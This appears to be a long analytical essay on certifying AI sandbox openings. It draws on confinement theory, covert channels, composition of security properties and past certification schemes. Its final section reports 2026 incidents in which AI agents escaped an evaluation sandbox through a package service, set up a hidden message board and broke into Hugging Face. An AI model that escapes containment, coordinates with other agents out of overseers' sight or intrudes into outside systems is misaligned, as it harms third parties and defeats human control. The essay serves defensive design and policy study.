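A reference monitor controls what a program can reach, but the program may still misuse data it has permission to read. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. The program might do its job perfectly and also pass the data to the program's owner. The customer could use a wrong answer as evidence for a complaint, but would usually see no sign of a leak.

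Lampson listed ways this could happen. The program could remember the data until its owner next called it, write the data to a file the owner can read, or send the owner a message. It could also hide a few bits in the bill for its services, since the owner has to receive a copy. Lampson sorted the routes into three classes, which all have possible counterparts in an AI sandbox:

| Class | What it is | Lampson's example | Possible AI counterpart |
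|---|---|---|---|
| Storage channel | Storage the program can write and an outsider can read | A temporary file | A package service shared with other agents |
| Legitimate channel | An output the program is supposed to produce | The bill | The address in a permitted web request |
| Covert channel | Something nobody meant to carry information | The program's effect on the computer's speed | The timing of permitted requests |

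The simplest solution is total isolation, in which the program may not call any other program. Lampson rejected this as impractical, because even reading a file means calling the operating system. He proposed a weaker rule, transitivity, under which a confined program may call only programs that are confined or trusted. A program is trusted if the customer believes it won't leak the data or help a confined program leak it.

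Under this rule, any certificate has to cover transitive access. The package mirror in the spreadsheet errand needs the internet, so the sandbox's owner can't fully confine it and has to trust it. A tester who requests a few packages and checks that the right ones arrive learns very little about whether that trust is justified. The tester also needs to know what else the mirror will fetch or store on request and which other services it calls. Each of those services has to be confined or trusted in turn.

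A useful certificate for the mirror would therefore list which services the tester examined and which the tester assumed were safe. The second list may be long. Anderson noticed the same problem in military networks, where computers accepted each other's messages on the "questionable basis" that the machine at the other end was secure. A malicious user who controlled one machine might compromise the whole network.

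### How the risk grows with the number of openings

Suppose each opening has the same probability p of failing over some period, such as a year, and that the failures are independent. One opening holds with probability 1 − p, so all n openings hold with probability (1 − p)^n. The barrier fails if at least one opening fails:

P(barrier fails) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a barrier has 40 openings and each has a 1% chance of failing, the barrier has about a 33% chance of failing. Removing 20 openings reduces this to 18%, and so does keeping all 40 but halving each one's chance of failing to 0.5%. The two changes have nearly the same effect because, when the risk is small, it is close to the number of openings multiplied by each one's chance of failing. Switching off 20 unused connectors is probably much easier than making 40 closures twice as reliable.

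The formula fits attacks better than fires, because an attacker can try all 40 openings and needs only one to work, whereas a defective seal matters only if a fire reaches it.

To keep the barrier's risk of failure below 1% with 40 openings, each opening could have only about a 0.025% chance of failing, or one in 4,000. A tester relying on random trials alone would need about 12,000 without a single failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate was that low. Even then, the trials might not resemble what a determined attacker would do.

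A second closure can help much more than a small improvement to the first. Suppose a request must pass a permission check inside the agent's runtime and then a proxy outside it, and each misses 1% of bad requests. If they fail independently, only 0.01% of bad requests get past both. With 40 such openings, the barrier's risk is then about 0.4%.

Shared flaws quickly remove this advantage. If one-tenth of each closure's failures come from a shared flaw, such as a bug in a code library that both use, the two fail together at least 0.1% of the time, even if their other failures never coincide.

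| Openings | Closures on each | Chance one opening fails | Chance the barrier fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | One, failing 1% of the time | 1% | 33% |
| 20 | One, failing 1% of the time | 1% | 18% |
| 40 | One, failing 0.5% of the time | 0.5% | 18% |
| 40 | Two at 1%, independent | 0.01% | 0.4% |
| 40 | Two at 1%, a tenth of failures shared | 0.11% | 4.2% |
| 40 | Two at 1%, half of failures shared | 0.5% | 18% |
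| 40 | Two at 1%, all failures shared | 1% | 33% |

Saltzer and Schroeder recommended locks that need two keys, like those on a bank's safe-deposit boxes. If different programs, organisations or people hold the keys, no single accident or deception is enough to open the lock. But the same misleading text may get past two filters built on the same language model. A certificate for each filter wouldn't reveal this, because it would give only that filter's own failure rate.

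Many sandboxes send all their traffic through one proxy. If a flaw in the proxy is the only thing that can go wrong, and there is a 1% chance that one exists, the barrier has a 1% chance of failing instead of 33%. But if the proxy fails, all 40 openings fail at once. Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to minimise mechanisms that all users depend on, partly because such a mechanism has to satisfy every user and partly because it can carry information between them.

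### Secure parts can make an insecure whole

Contrary to the formula's assumption, a barrier whose openings are all safe can still leak secrets, even when every closure works exactly as it did in testing.

Theorists often define secrecy with two groups of users, High and Low, where High's inputs are secret and Low must not learn about them. A system has noninterference if removing High's inputs, while keeping Low's the same, never changes what Low sees. In the agent's case, High could be the user's mailbox and Low anyone who reads the public web.

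Brackin, Foley and colleagues (1996), in *Romulus, A Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment*, credit this definition to Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer. It works only for systems whose outputs depend entirely on their inputs. The outputs of real systems also depend on chance and timing, so a later version, deducibility security, requires instead that Low can't rule out any sequence of High inputs from what it sees. A system can meet this requirement even if Low is 99% sure what High did.

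McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, examined what happens when someone connects several secure systems. The connection can destroy the security property that each system had. As Brackin and colleagues explain, two processes can each have deducibility security and still leak secrets once joined.

Bishop (2009) uses three systems, named Hughie, Louie and Dewey, to teach the problem. Hughie handles secrets but has no outputs, so it can't leak. Louie and Dewey write to a place that anyone can read, but they have no inputs, so they have no secrets to leak. All three satisfy noninterference.

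Now suppose that Louie and Dewey also send messages to Hughie, each through a buffer that holds one message. When a buffer is full, its sender has to wait until Hughie empties it. Hughie can therefore decide whether Louie or Dewey moves first by choosing which buffer to empty. Anyone who watches the public output can see which one moved first, so each choice reveals one bit of a secret. The designer meant the buffers to carry messages only to Hughie, but Hughie can use full buffers to send information back.

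Such return routes, known as feedback, cause much of the trouble. Zakinthinos and Lee proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives composition when there is no feedback, and they found a way to connect systems with feedback while preserving noninterference. But an AI agent is a feedback loop by design, since each tool's output affects the model's next call.

### Properties that survive composition

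Some stronger definitions of security still hold when components are connected. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) describes one called restrictiveness, which limits what users can infer about sensitive information. If every component is restrictive, the connected system is too.

*A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) compares how well several definitions of security hold when systems are connected in different ways. Running two systems side by side causes few problems. Feeding one system's output into another preserves some properties, and feedback preserves fewer. Separability, which requires that anything Low might see is possible alongside anything High might do, is preserved in both cases. The rule is simple, but a useful agent would often break it. For example, people connect an agent to a calendar so that its actions elsewhere, such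 as booking a train, depend on what the calendar contains.

McLean also found that an apparently harmless update can break a secrecy guarantee. Suppose a system may send Low any number, regardless of what High enters, so Low learns nothing from the number. A programmer then writes a version that always sends the number High entered. The old version was also permitted to send each of these numbers, so the new one would pass a test of permitted outputs, but it leaks every number High enters. A certificate for secrecy would therefore need to apply to a specific version of the software.

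Security theorists handle composition better than most software tools do. In *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, Rafnsson and Sabelfeld studied the form of noninterference that several practical program-checking tools enforce. Two programs can each satisfy it and still be insecure when they run in parallel.

Guttman and Rowe (2015), in *A Cut Principle for Information Flow*, give the result that comes closest to supporting a rule for openings. They model a system as places connected by one-way channels. A cut is a set of channels that every route from a secret to an observer must cross, like all the openings in a wall. They prove that if an observer watching the whole cut can learn nothing about the secret, nobody beyond the cut can either.

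The word "whole" matters because checking each channel in the cut separately isn't enough. Suppose a secret is either 0 or 1 and a sandbox has two outgoing channels. One carries the result of a fair coin toss. The other carries the same result if the secret is 0 and the opposite result if it is 1. Each channel alone reveals nothing about the secret, so a tester checking them separately would pass both. But someone who sees both channels can learn the secret by checking whether the results match.

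Guttman and Rowe extend the principle to systems that must reveal something. A weather company might sell detailed data to airlines and coarse data to radio stations. The stations inevitably learn a little about the detailed data, since a warm reading rules out snow. If the company shows that only the coarse data crosses the cut, no recipient beyond it can learn more than the coarse data reveals.

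The guarantee also holds when the far side changes, as long as the changes cause no new behaviour at the cut. In one of their examples, a company keeps its guarantee about outgoing traffic even though the internet beyond its routers keeps changing. A sandbox's owner would like the same assurance about remote services, but the condition is hard to meet with an agent, because a service that changes its replies can produce a new pattern of messages at the opening.

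### Two tools that leak together

Suppose a company gives an agent a mail reader and a web poster. The mail reader can open the user's messages but can't send anything beyond the mail server. A tester fills a mailbox with marked secrets, runs the reader and finds that none leak. The web poster publishes text on a public site but can't access the user's mail or files. The tester runs it on a computer full of marked secrets, and none appear on the site. Both tools correctly pass their tests.

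An agent with both the mail reader and the web poster can read a private message and publish it without either tool malfunctioning. The message enters the agent's transcript, and the web poster publishes whatever text the model gives it. The poster passed its test because no private text reached its input, but the mail reader now supplies some. A prompt injection in an email could cause the leak, or the model could misjudge what the user wanted to share.

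Something similar happened in 2025 with Microsoft Copilot, an assistant that can read users' mail. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) reports that a flaw called EchoLeak let an incoming email make Copilot send out sensitive data without any action by the user.

Testing every combination of tools would take a lot of work. A set of 40 tools contains 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. The 950 MCP servers in Anthropic's directory would make about 450,000 pairs, even if each server offered only one tool.

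A more practical approach is to put conditions on each certificate, as a firestop listing does when it specifies the kind of pipe. The web poster's certificate could exclude agents that can also read private data. An installer can see whether a pipe is plastic before sealing the gap, but an agent's combination of tools may not exist until it starts work. Pirch and colleagues note that a skill, a set of written instructions for a task, can lead to different tool calls depending on the model and the context. The runtime would therefore have to enforce the condition during each task. Some newer defences try to do this by tracking where private text goes.

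### Covert channels

Even a perfect check on every designed opening would leave covert channels. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes them as typically a side effect of trusted software working *properly*, so there may be no bug to fix.

One of Lampson's examples uses file locks. Many systems prevent one program from writing to a file while another has it open. A program that is only allowed to read the file can still open and close it, and an outsider can tell whether it is open by trying to write to it. With a few files and an agreed order of steps, the two can pass a stream of bits. Lampson classed this as a storage channel because the lock is a form of storage, although nobody designed the lock to carry messages.

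A program can also signal by varying how heavily it uses the computer while another program measures the slowdown. Other activity adds noise, but noise alone doesn't close the channel. As long as the first program has any measurable effect, codes from information theory can get a message through reliably, though perhaps very slowly.

How much a slow channel matters depends on the size of the secret. At one bit per second, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in a little over four minutes, while a one-megabyte file would take about three months. Lampson suggested limiting a covert channel's capacity as a less demanding alternative to closing it, and the Orange Book, a US government standard for certifying computers, later set guidelines for such limits.

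To close these channels fully, the system has to make everything an outsider can observe independent of the secret. Lampson called this masking. For example, a customer could work out the bill in advance from published prices, and the operating system could slow a program down or create pointless disk activity to hide its real workload. A sandbox could similarly release web requests at fixed intervals, whether or not the agent had anything to send. This would cause delays for its users and waste traffic.

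The owner would also have to know which channels exist. Lampson thought their number was surprisingly large but finite, and that a designer had to list and block them all. But he doubted there was any rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. His own list covered every kind he could think of.

A covert channel can use anything that one program can affect and another can observe, including memory, disk activity, error messages, temperature and time. Proving that a list of covert channels is complete would require a complete description of the system, and every practical description leaves out details of the hardware or software. A proof can show that the described system has no other channels, but the real system may have one in the omitted details.

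This also limits Guttman and Rowe's theorem, which applies to the channels on the map, because nobody can show that the map of a realistic sandbox includes every channel. A certifier can still publish a useful inventory of the known channels, say how people searched for them and limit their capacity, but can't guarantee that the list is complete.

### What certificates can guarantee

Checks at individual openings work best for rules about actions. A rule such as "The agent never deletes a calendar event" is either kept or broken in a single run, and a complete record of that run shows which. Enforcing the rule requires a working check at every opening that could carry a deletion, because the agent needs only one without a check. If the list of such openings is complete, those checks are enough to block deletion across the whole sandbox, however the agent combines its tools, unless some sequence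 of permitted commands has the same effect.

Secrecy, however, can't be established by certifying each channel separately, even if every certificate is accurate. McLean points out that properties like noninterference belong to the whole set of things a system might do. A record might show that an agent posted the word "yes", but it can't show whether the agent would have posted "no" if the user's mail had been different. To find out, a tester has to vary the secret and watch all the outgoing channels together.

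Not every opening needs a certificate for every purpose, either. Under Guttman and Rowe's principle, protecting one complete cut is enough, and that cut doesn't have to be the sandbox's outer wall. If no private data can enter the sandbox, its tool for posting to the web can't leak any, so the owner doesn't need a secrecy check at that opening. The agent might still post something defamatory, so the owner may want to check its actions there.

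These results hold no matter who does the testing. Anderson wanted proof that a design was secure and evidence that the finished system matched it, and a builder could supply both. But Saltzer and Schroeder argued that designs should not be secret, so that many reviewers could examine the mechanism and sceptical users could judge whether it was adequate.

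## The record of earlier schemes that certified computer barriers

Most customers can't check a proof of security, even when the design is open. In 1981 the US Defense Department set up a centre at the National Security Agency (NSA) to examine commercial computer products and publish the results. Governments have run similar schemes ever since. Four are useful precedents for AI sandboxes: the Orange Book, the Common Criteria, the US list of cross-domain solutions, and FIPS 140.

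Their records are only observational evidence about what listing does for security, because nobody chose products at random for certification. A vendor that pays for a certificate may already have cared more about security, which would make certification look more effective than it is. Certified products also tend to protect valuable secrets and attract skilled attackers, which would make it look less effective.

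### The Orange Book

The centre published its criteria in 1983, and they became known as the Orange Book, after the colour of the cover. Government evaluators studied each product, placed it in a class and entered it in the Evaluated Products List. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) summarises the classes, from least to most secure:

| Class | Name | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
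| D | Minimal protection | None; for products that failed to reach a higher class |
| C1 | Discretionary security protection | Users can control who opens their files |
| C2 | Controlled access protection | Individual logins, audit records, no leftover data in new files |
| B1 | Labeled security protection | Labels such as "Secret", which ordinary users can't override |
| B2 | Structured protection | A clearly structured design and a search for covert channels |
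| B3 | Security domains | A reference monitor small enough to analyse and test |
| A1 | Verified design | Mathematical verification of the design |

From B2 upward, developers had to estimate how fast each covert channel could leak data. Under the guidelines, more than 100 bits per second counted as high, because many older terminals ran at about that speed, and less than one bit per second was acceptable in most settings. But an encryption key is so short that it can leak within minutes even at one bit per second, so the limit protected large files much better than it protected keys.

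Few products underwent this analysis. The yearly figures in Lipner (2015), *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, add up to 76 evaluations between 1984 and 1998, of which 15 were at B2 or above. Lipner, who had reviewed the criteria before publication, recalls that the centre expected vendors to start at C2 and move up as demand grew.

The expected demand for certified systems never came. Digital Equipment, a large computer maker, cancelled its high-security system in 1990 because too few customers wanted it. These systems also took a lot of labour to build. *TCSEC* (Smith, 2013) reports that the security core of LOCK, a system aimed at an A1 rating, took 211,000 hours, or more than 100 years of full-time work for one person. The team finished its proofs and shipped a product but never completed the evaluation. The software was also hard to move to newer hardware.

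Evaluators and vendors also disagreed about what the criteria meant. A draft had named IBM's RACF, an add-on that controlled access to mainframe files, as an example of C2, but in 1984 RACF received only a C1, apparently because it didn't ensure that new files were free of old data. Other disputes were about wording, such as whether a message channel between two programs counted as a "named object". Evaluators and vendors posted more than 2,500 entries about such questions in an online forum. One entry from 1988 defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

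A furnace test leaves less room for this kind of argument, because the cool side of a wall either stays within the temperature limit or doesn't. A standard for AI channels would have to define terms such as "destination" and "private data" precisely enough for two testers to reach the same result. Otherwise vendors will write documents to satisfy the evaluators, as they did in the 1980s, when some produced design documents that their own programmers never used.

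### Windows NT without a network

According to Microsoft, its Windows NT 3.5 operating system earned a C2 rating in August 1995 with a set of updates called Service Pack 3 installed. The evaluation didn't cover a computer connected to a network. Novell, which sold a rival network operating system, pointed out that installing a network card took an NT machine outside the tested configuration.

Novell had an obvious interest in saying so, but Microsoft's own *C2 evaluation and certification for Windows NT* also describes a narrow evaluation. It explains that the company left out some components to save time, and suggests that networking might not need a separate evaluation under the centre's network criteria. The classes were part of the problem too. Schaefer recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the Orange Book's classes were written for standalone computers.

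Buyers didn't always look at these limits. GCN's *C2 rating aside, NT isn't secure* (1995) reports that the Defense Information Systems Agency approved NT installations even though a report had found the system's login, access and audit features inadequate. The agency's chief information officer hadn't known the report's conclusions and had relied on the rating: "We look to NSA for authority on these matters."

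A networked version of NT eventually passed. The US government announced a C2 result for NT 4.0 on December 2, 1999, according to a paper in the SANS Institute's collection. Microsoft's *Windows NT C2 Evaluations* says the evaluation covered six roles for servers and workstations, both on a network and alone. By then NT 4.0 had been on sale for more than three years, and its successor, Windows 2000, went on sale about two months later.

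The 1995 rating was accurate for the machine the evaluators examined. But the evaluation left out the network connection, which was the opening that mattered for most offices. An AI sandbox's rating could have the same problem if a laboratory tested the sandbox with every connector switched off.

### The Common Criteria

The Orange Book scheme accepted only US vendors, and European governments had their own schemes, so an international company might have to pay for two evaluations of the same product. In 1999 governments agreed to replace these schemes with the Common Criteria. Lipner reports that by 2015, 17 countries were carrying out evaluations and nine more accepted the results.

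A vendor usually starts from a protection profile, a template of security requirements for one type of product, such as a smartcard. The vendor then writes a security target, which describes the product and the security claims to be checked. A laboratory accredited by a national scheme tests those claims, and the scheme issues the certificate. Evaluation assurance levels, from 1 to 7, describe how closely the laboratory examined the product. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) reports that an evaluation can take months or years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

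The main criticism is that the vendor decides what the laboratory examines. Janovsky and colleagues cite the computer scientist Jonathan Shapiro's analysis of a version of Windows certified at level 4. The evaluation assumed that the system's users were well managed and not hostile. A buyer who saw only "level 4" wouldn't know about this assumption, which couldn't hold for an internet server.

Vendors also have little reason to ask for a harder test than their competitors do. Jackson observes in *The Common Criteria* (2007) that a vendor with a cheaper product may do best with the lowest evaluation level buyers accept. US agencies were supposed to buy evaluated products but could evade the rule fairly easily. Shapiro told Route Fifty (*Under attack*, 2007) that evaluation was no worse than other kinds of inspection, but "not cost-effective".

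The US scheme later gave vendors less choice. In 2014 NIAP, the body that runs the scheme, stated that broad evaluations of operating systems didn't improve security enough to justify their cost, and it moved to narrower tests of specified features. Commercial laboratories now test products against requirements written for each technology (NIAP, 2023). This is closer to a furnace test, because every product of one type faces the same requirements. But the tests mostly check that security features work as specified, and an attacker may use a part of the product that the specification doesn't cover.

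### Whether certified products have fewer flaws

The most useful data come from Janovsky and colleagues, who collected 5,356 Common Criteria certificates, 1,631 of them still active. They used software to match the certified products to a US government database of publicly known flaws and found at least one flaw for 362 certificates, about 7%.

The true proportion is probably higher. The software matched only 684 certificates to products in the database, and about 89% of the matches were correct in a sample of 100 that the researchers checked by hand. They left smartcards out of most of the analysis because that industry rarely reports flaws to the database.

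They then looked at whether products certified at higher assurance levels had fewer or less severe flaws. They used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with zero meaning no relationship. The correlation between assurance level and the number of flaws was −0.02, effectively zero. The correlation with average severity was −0.28, so products certified at higher levels tended to have somewhat less severe flaws. Some individual requirements had a stronger link with severity, including test coverage (−0.33) and vulnerability assessment (−0.34).

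Closer testing may have removed the worst flaws. But products certified at high levels also tend to be smaller and simpler, and the analysis didn't separate the two explanations. It also had no comparison group of similar uncertified products, so it shows how products at different levels compare but not whether certification itself helps. The most common types of flaw, such as writing past the end of a block of memory, were similar to those in open-source software.

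About 41% of the flaws had appeared in the database before the products were certified. Laboratories did not necessarily miss them all, because the matching sometimes ignored small version changes and a vendor may already have fixed the problem.

The same study describes ROCA, a flaw in certified chips made by Infineon. A software library on the chips generated weak encryption keys, and Estonia's national identity cards used that library. In June 2017 a memo to all EU members named two affected card products, but not the chip's manufacturer. Estonia's government did not learn that its cards were vulnerable until early September, shortly before an election in which people could vote online with them.

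Janovsky and colleagues tried to trace the problem through the certificates. They started from the two products in the memo, found the certificates for the chips inside them, and then found more than 100 other certificates that referred to those chips. Estonia's card wasn't among them, because it used a different certified chip with the same faulty library. A listing for an AI channel would need to name its shared components as well as the services it calls. Otherwise an owner may not know which closures to replace when one library fails.

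### Cross-domain solutions

The closest precedent for a listed AI channel is a cross-domain solution, a device that passes data between networks of different classification, such as a secret military network and an unclassified one. Owners of secret networks, like builders of AI sandboxes, want isolation but need some connections.

Until the early 1990s, people moved messages between separated networks by hand. Loughry (2014), in *Security Test and Evaluation of Cross Domain Systems*, describes a skilled operator who read a message from one network, threw a switch and retyped the message into the other, sometimes with changes. This was too slow for the first Gulf War. Some commanders bypassed the rules that kept networks apart, and secret information spilled. The first automated device, Radiant Mercury, came out of that experience.

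According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019), a modern device blocks all traffic by default and acts as a proxy, so the original network traffic never passes straight through. It inspects the data, removes or changes anything that breaks the rules and sends on what remains. If part of the device fails, the channel should close. Some devices include a data diode, hardware that lets data travel in only one direction.

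*Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)* (Adam, 2024), a US Defense Department presentation, contrasts cross-domain solutions with firewalls. A firewall blocks some traffic on a connection that is normally open. A cross-domain solution allows some traffic through a connection that is normally closed, and it lets fewer services through than a firewall does and checks the content more closely.

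### How the United States tests and lists them

An NSA office, the National Cross Domain Strategy and Management Office, oversees the testing and keeps a "baseline" list of devices. The Defense Department may deploy only devices on this list, though some top-secret networks can use a different approval process.

Testing starts in a laboratory. A full assessment covers every feature, even those the customer doesn't plan to use. This prevents vendors from leaving out awkward components, as Microsoft did with NT. After the vendor changes the device, a "delta" assessment covers all the changes since the last test. A "regression" assessment checks the fixes for any problems testers found.

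Testers then examine the device where it will operate, or where staff configure it before deployment. Loughry explains that the laboratory result isn't enough because each site writes its own rules about what may pass, while the laboratory uses only a representative set. At each site, an official acting for the data's owner must also accept the remaining risk in writing. When Loughry wrote, this approval lasted at most three years and depended on nobody making security-relevant changes without permission. Adam lists routine patching and annual reapproval.

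The same two steps could be used to certify an AI channel. A laboratory could test a proxy, and someone at each company could then test it with the company's own allowlist and services. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that an owner's decision to accept the risk of one device doesn't automatically apply to another. It also warns that nobody can measure a system's security without knowing how people will use it.

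The NSA office sets its requirements in a program called Raise the Bar, which it updates every year. NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office* says the program covers all cross-domain solutions that protect US classified information, and those for export. The detailed standards are on restricted government sites, so outsiders can't judge how demanding the tests are.

Vendors have published the main design principles, which they call RAIN, for redundant, always invoked, independent and non-bypassable. Owl Cyber Defense's *Learn About Commercial Cross Domain Solutions* presents them as a way to avoid a single point of failure.

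- **Redundant:** If one filter misses something, another can still catch it. Forcepoint's *Does Your Transfer Guard Raise The Bar?* interprets the principles as two independent filters for each type of data.
- **Always invoked:** Every item has to go through the filters, including items from users or systems that the owner trusts.
- **Independent:** Developers build each function separately, so one programming mistake is less likely to defeat two of them.
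- **Non-bypassable:** No other route leads around the filters, whether through the software, the hardware or the building.

The requirements "always invoked" and "non-bypassable" restate Anderson's rule that every access must go through the reference monitor. Redundant filters must also be independent, because a shared flaw can cancel most of the benefit of a second filter. For example, two sandbox filters built on the same language model would not be independent.

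The Australian Cyber Security Centre says that when these devices handle complex data, they can only reduce the capacity of covert channels, because there are countless ways to hide data inside other data. It recommends allowing few types of data, since complex data is harder to check. A fixed-format message with a ship's position and speed is fairly easy to check, but an AI agent's web requests, code and free text are much harder, so a laboratory could probably promise less about them.

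The process is also slow and expensive. Adam estimates that a new device takes at least two to five years to develop and costs millions of dollars. The laboratory assessment alone took months for a device described in *X-ARBITOR*, an announcement from the US Air Force Research Laboratory. In *A Brief Note on Raise the Bar and One-Way Transfer*, Owl Cyber Defense expected the stricter rules to raise costs and drive some vendors out of the market. Adam advises buyers to consider whether they could change their systems to avoid needing a device, which is often sensible advice for an AI connector too.

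### FIPS 140 and its queue

FIPS 140 is a US standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and protects keys. Federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive information generally have to use validated modules, so vendors need a certificate to sell to them. An accredited laboratory tests the module and sends a report to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose reviewers question the laboratory and vendor before issuing a certificate.

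The review became a serious bottleneck after NIST introduced the current version, FIPS 140-3. *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*, by the consultancy Corsec, says only 19 modules had completed the process by February 2024, after about two years of submissions. NIST then offered provisional validations to modules that had been waiting since before 2024. This didn't shorten the wait much, according to Lawlor (2025), who works for a testing laboratory. In September 2025, 236 modules were in NIST's process and another 243 were still in testing, with an estimated 15 people available to review them.

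The queue has since shrunk quickly. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026), an archive of NIST's public list, shows 295 entries on June 28, 2026. The total fell to 244 by July 24, and sec-certs recorded 217 on August 10. By November 24, NIST's *Modules In Process List* had 182 entries, with only 12 of them waiting for a review to start. Eight of the 12 had been waiting for less than a month. The other four, all SK hynix storage drives, had been waiting since 2025.

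Older estimates of the wait are therefore out of date. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* describes a queue of nearly two years before review begins, which no longer matches NIST's list. The report estimates that the whole process, including preparation and laboratory testing, takes 18 to 30 months and costs at least $200,000.

A certificate can take months even when the queue is short, because the review itself takes time. The security company SafeLogic submitted a module on May 19, 2026 (Archer, 2026, *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*). Six months later, NIST still listed the module as going through reviewers' comments.

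NIST sped up validation partly by checking less. Lawlor reports that NIST planned "focused reviews" for some modules, including software at the lowest security level. atsec's *Updates on the ACMVP at ICMC 2026* describes how NIST is also working with laboratories and vendors to automate parts of validation. Shorter reviews may be a good use of scarce staff if the laboratories' work is reliable, but there are no published figures on whether they miss more flaws.

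### When a patch invalidates a certificate

A certificate usually covers one version of a product. If someone finds a flaw, the vendor can fix it within days, but the fixed version needs its own approval. Until then, customers have to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a safer one without a certificate. If their contracts or regulations require the certificate, they may have to keep using the flawed version.

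Suppose a vendor releases an update every month, and each update takes six months to certify. Even if the vendor submits each update as soon as it is released, the newest certified version will always be six to seven months old. An attacker can read the notes for later updates to learn which flaws the certified version still has.

The aircraft carrier USS *Theodore Roosevelt* waited almost 17 months for a new cross-domain system. Loughry traces the delay to the system's operating system, Trusted Solaris 8, whose certificate listed specific computers that the manufacturer no longer sold. Newer computers needed a different version of the operating system, which meant certifying the cross-domain software again. The project's staff considered buying used computers, but they couldn't establish where the machines had been. The carrier left port without the system fully working, and technicians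 later had to fly out to install it at sea.

The change from FIPS 140-2 to FIPS 140-3 created another gap. Certificates under the old standard were due to expire on September 22, 2026, but Lawlor reported in October 2025 that vendors could no longer submit updates to them. For almost a year, therefore, a vendor that fixed a module could not add the fixed version to its old certificate.

The Common Criteria allow a vendor to make minor changes to a certified product without repeating the whole evaluation. Janovsky and colleagues examined 25 of these maintenance updates, all for products with publicly known flaws. One vendor left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the instructions to keep it switched off. Another took three years to fix three flaws that had been public before the product was certified. Several vendors argued that a flaw was outside the scope of the certificate,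 but the reasoning was in reports the public couldn't read.

The "delta" assessments for cross-domain solutions are a better model, because testers examine all the changes without repeating the whole evaluation. These assessments still take time, and a small change can affect parts of the system that didn't change. A scheme for AI channels could let vendors release urgent fixes immediately, while it marks the listing as provisional and sets a deadline for the test. Customers would briefly run an untested fix, which is usually less dangerous than running software for a long time with a flaw that attackers already know about.

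### Speed, scope and evidence

| Scheme | Who tests | What a listing covers | Example of time needed | Evidence that listed products fail less often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange Book | Government evaluators | One version in a stated configuration | NT 4.0 passed over three years after release | None; Lipner says they did no better under attack |
| Common Criteria | Accredited commercial laboratories | One version and the claims in its security target | Months to years | None against uncertified products; higher levels go with less severe flaws |
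| Cross-domain baseline | Laboratories and site testers overseen by NSA | One device, with separate approval for each site | Months in the laboratory; 2–5 years to develop a new device | No public data |
| FIPS 140 | Accredited laboratories, then NIST reviewers | One version of a cryptographic module | 18–30 months in ABI Research's estimate | No comparison with unvalidated modules |

The cross-domain baseline is the scheme most like the fire rule, but it has the least public evidence of how well it works. Its devices protect secret networks, so governments have good reasons not to publish the devices' failures. The devices may work very well, but outsiders can't tell. A scheme for AI channels could avoid this by requiring every listed vendor to report failures publicly.

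Lipner, who spent decades in the field, concluded that products evaluated under the Orange Book and early Common Criteria "fared no better under attack than any others". He based this on the flaws that researchers found from the late 1990s onward, without a controlled comparison, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed. But a large benefit should have been easier to see.

Testing can still be useful if it changes what vendors build or must disclose. Most major operating-system vendors sought C2 ratings, and the features C2 required, such as individual access controls, are now common, though Lipner leaves open whether vendors would have added them anyway. Public documents have also helped outsiders find flaws that testers missed. Janovsky and colleagues point to earlier researchers who read the security policies that vendors had published for FIPS 140 and found dangerously weak random-number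 generators in modules that had passed validation.

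## Reports of AI sandboxes that failed at a permitted opening

Most of the public evidence about AI sandboxes comes from companies describing their own failures. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published detailed accounts of agents that reached systems outside their sandboxes. Most of these agents got out through an opening that somebody had made on purpose or left open by mistake.

In the most serious case, agents at OpenAI used an internal package service to reach the internet, then broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets.

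### The package service at OpenAI

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. To measure the models' full abilities, the company ran the test without some of the safeguards it uses in its public products. Containing the models therefore depended more on the sandbox.

In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) called the sandbox a "highly isolated environment". The sandbox could use the network only to install packages through Artifactory, JFrog's package service, which OpenAI ran on its own computers. The sandbox had no direct internet connection, but the package service did.

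OpenAI knew about this opening and had a good reason for it. According to its August technical report, the service was there partly to keep sandboxes from contacting public package sites directly.

Agents also used the service to send requests to the internet, which gave them a way out, and to post messages for each other. On May 12, an agent that couldn't get a file it needed left a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Agents in other sandboxes, which OpenAI had intended to keep separate, found notes like this and added their own.

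The way out depended on previously unknown software flaws, but the message board didn't need a flaw at first, because the shared credential OpenAI had given the agents for installing packages also let them leave notes. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR with a researcher from Redwood Research, adds that Artifactory isn't explicitly designed to stop its users from communicating. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between July 8 and July 13.

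The message board was a storage channel in Lampson's sense. A search for software bugs could easily have missed it. A much simpler test, saving a file from one sandbox and checking whether it is visible from another, would have found it. But a tester would only try this after recognising that the package service connected the sandboxes to each other as well as to the internet.

### From the first note to the shutdown

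The main dates come from OpenAI's technical report:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first note for other agents |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through the package service |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but staff let the evaluation continue |
| July 4–5 | The service fails under heavy use, and investigators find that someone has gained administrator access |
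| July 6 | OpenAI brings a rebuilt service online |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| July 8 | Agents regain internet access and start a new message board |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that it has had an intrusion |
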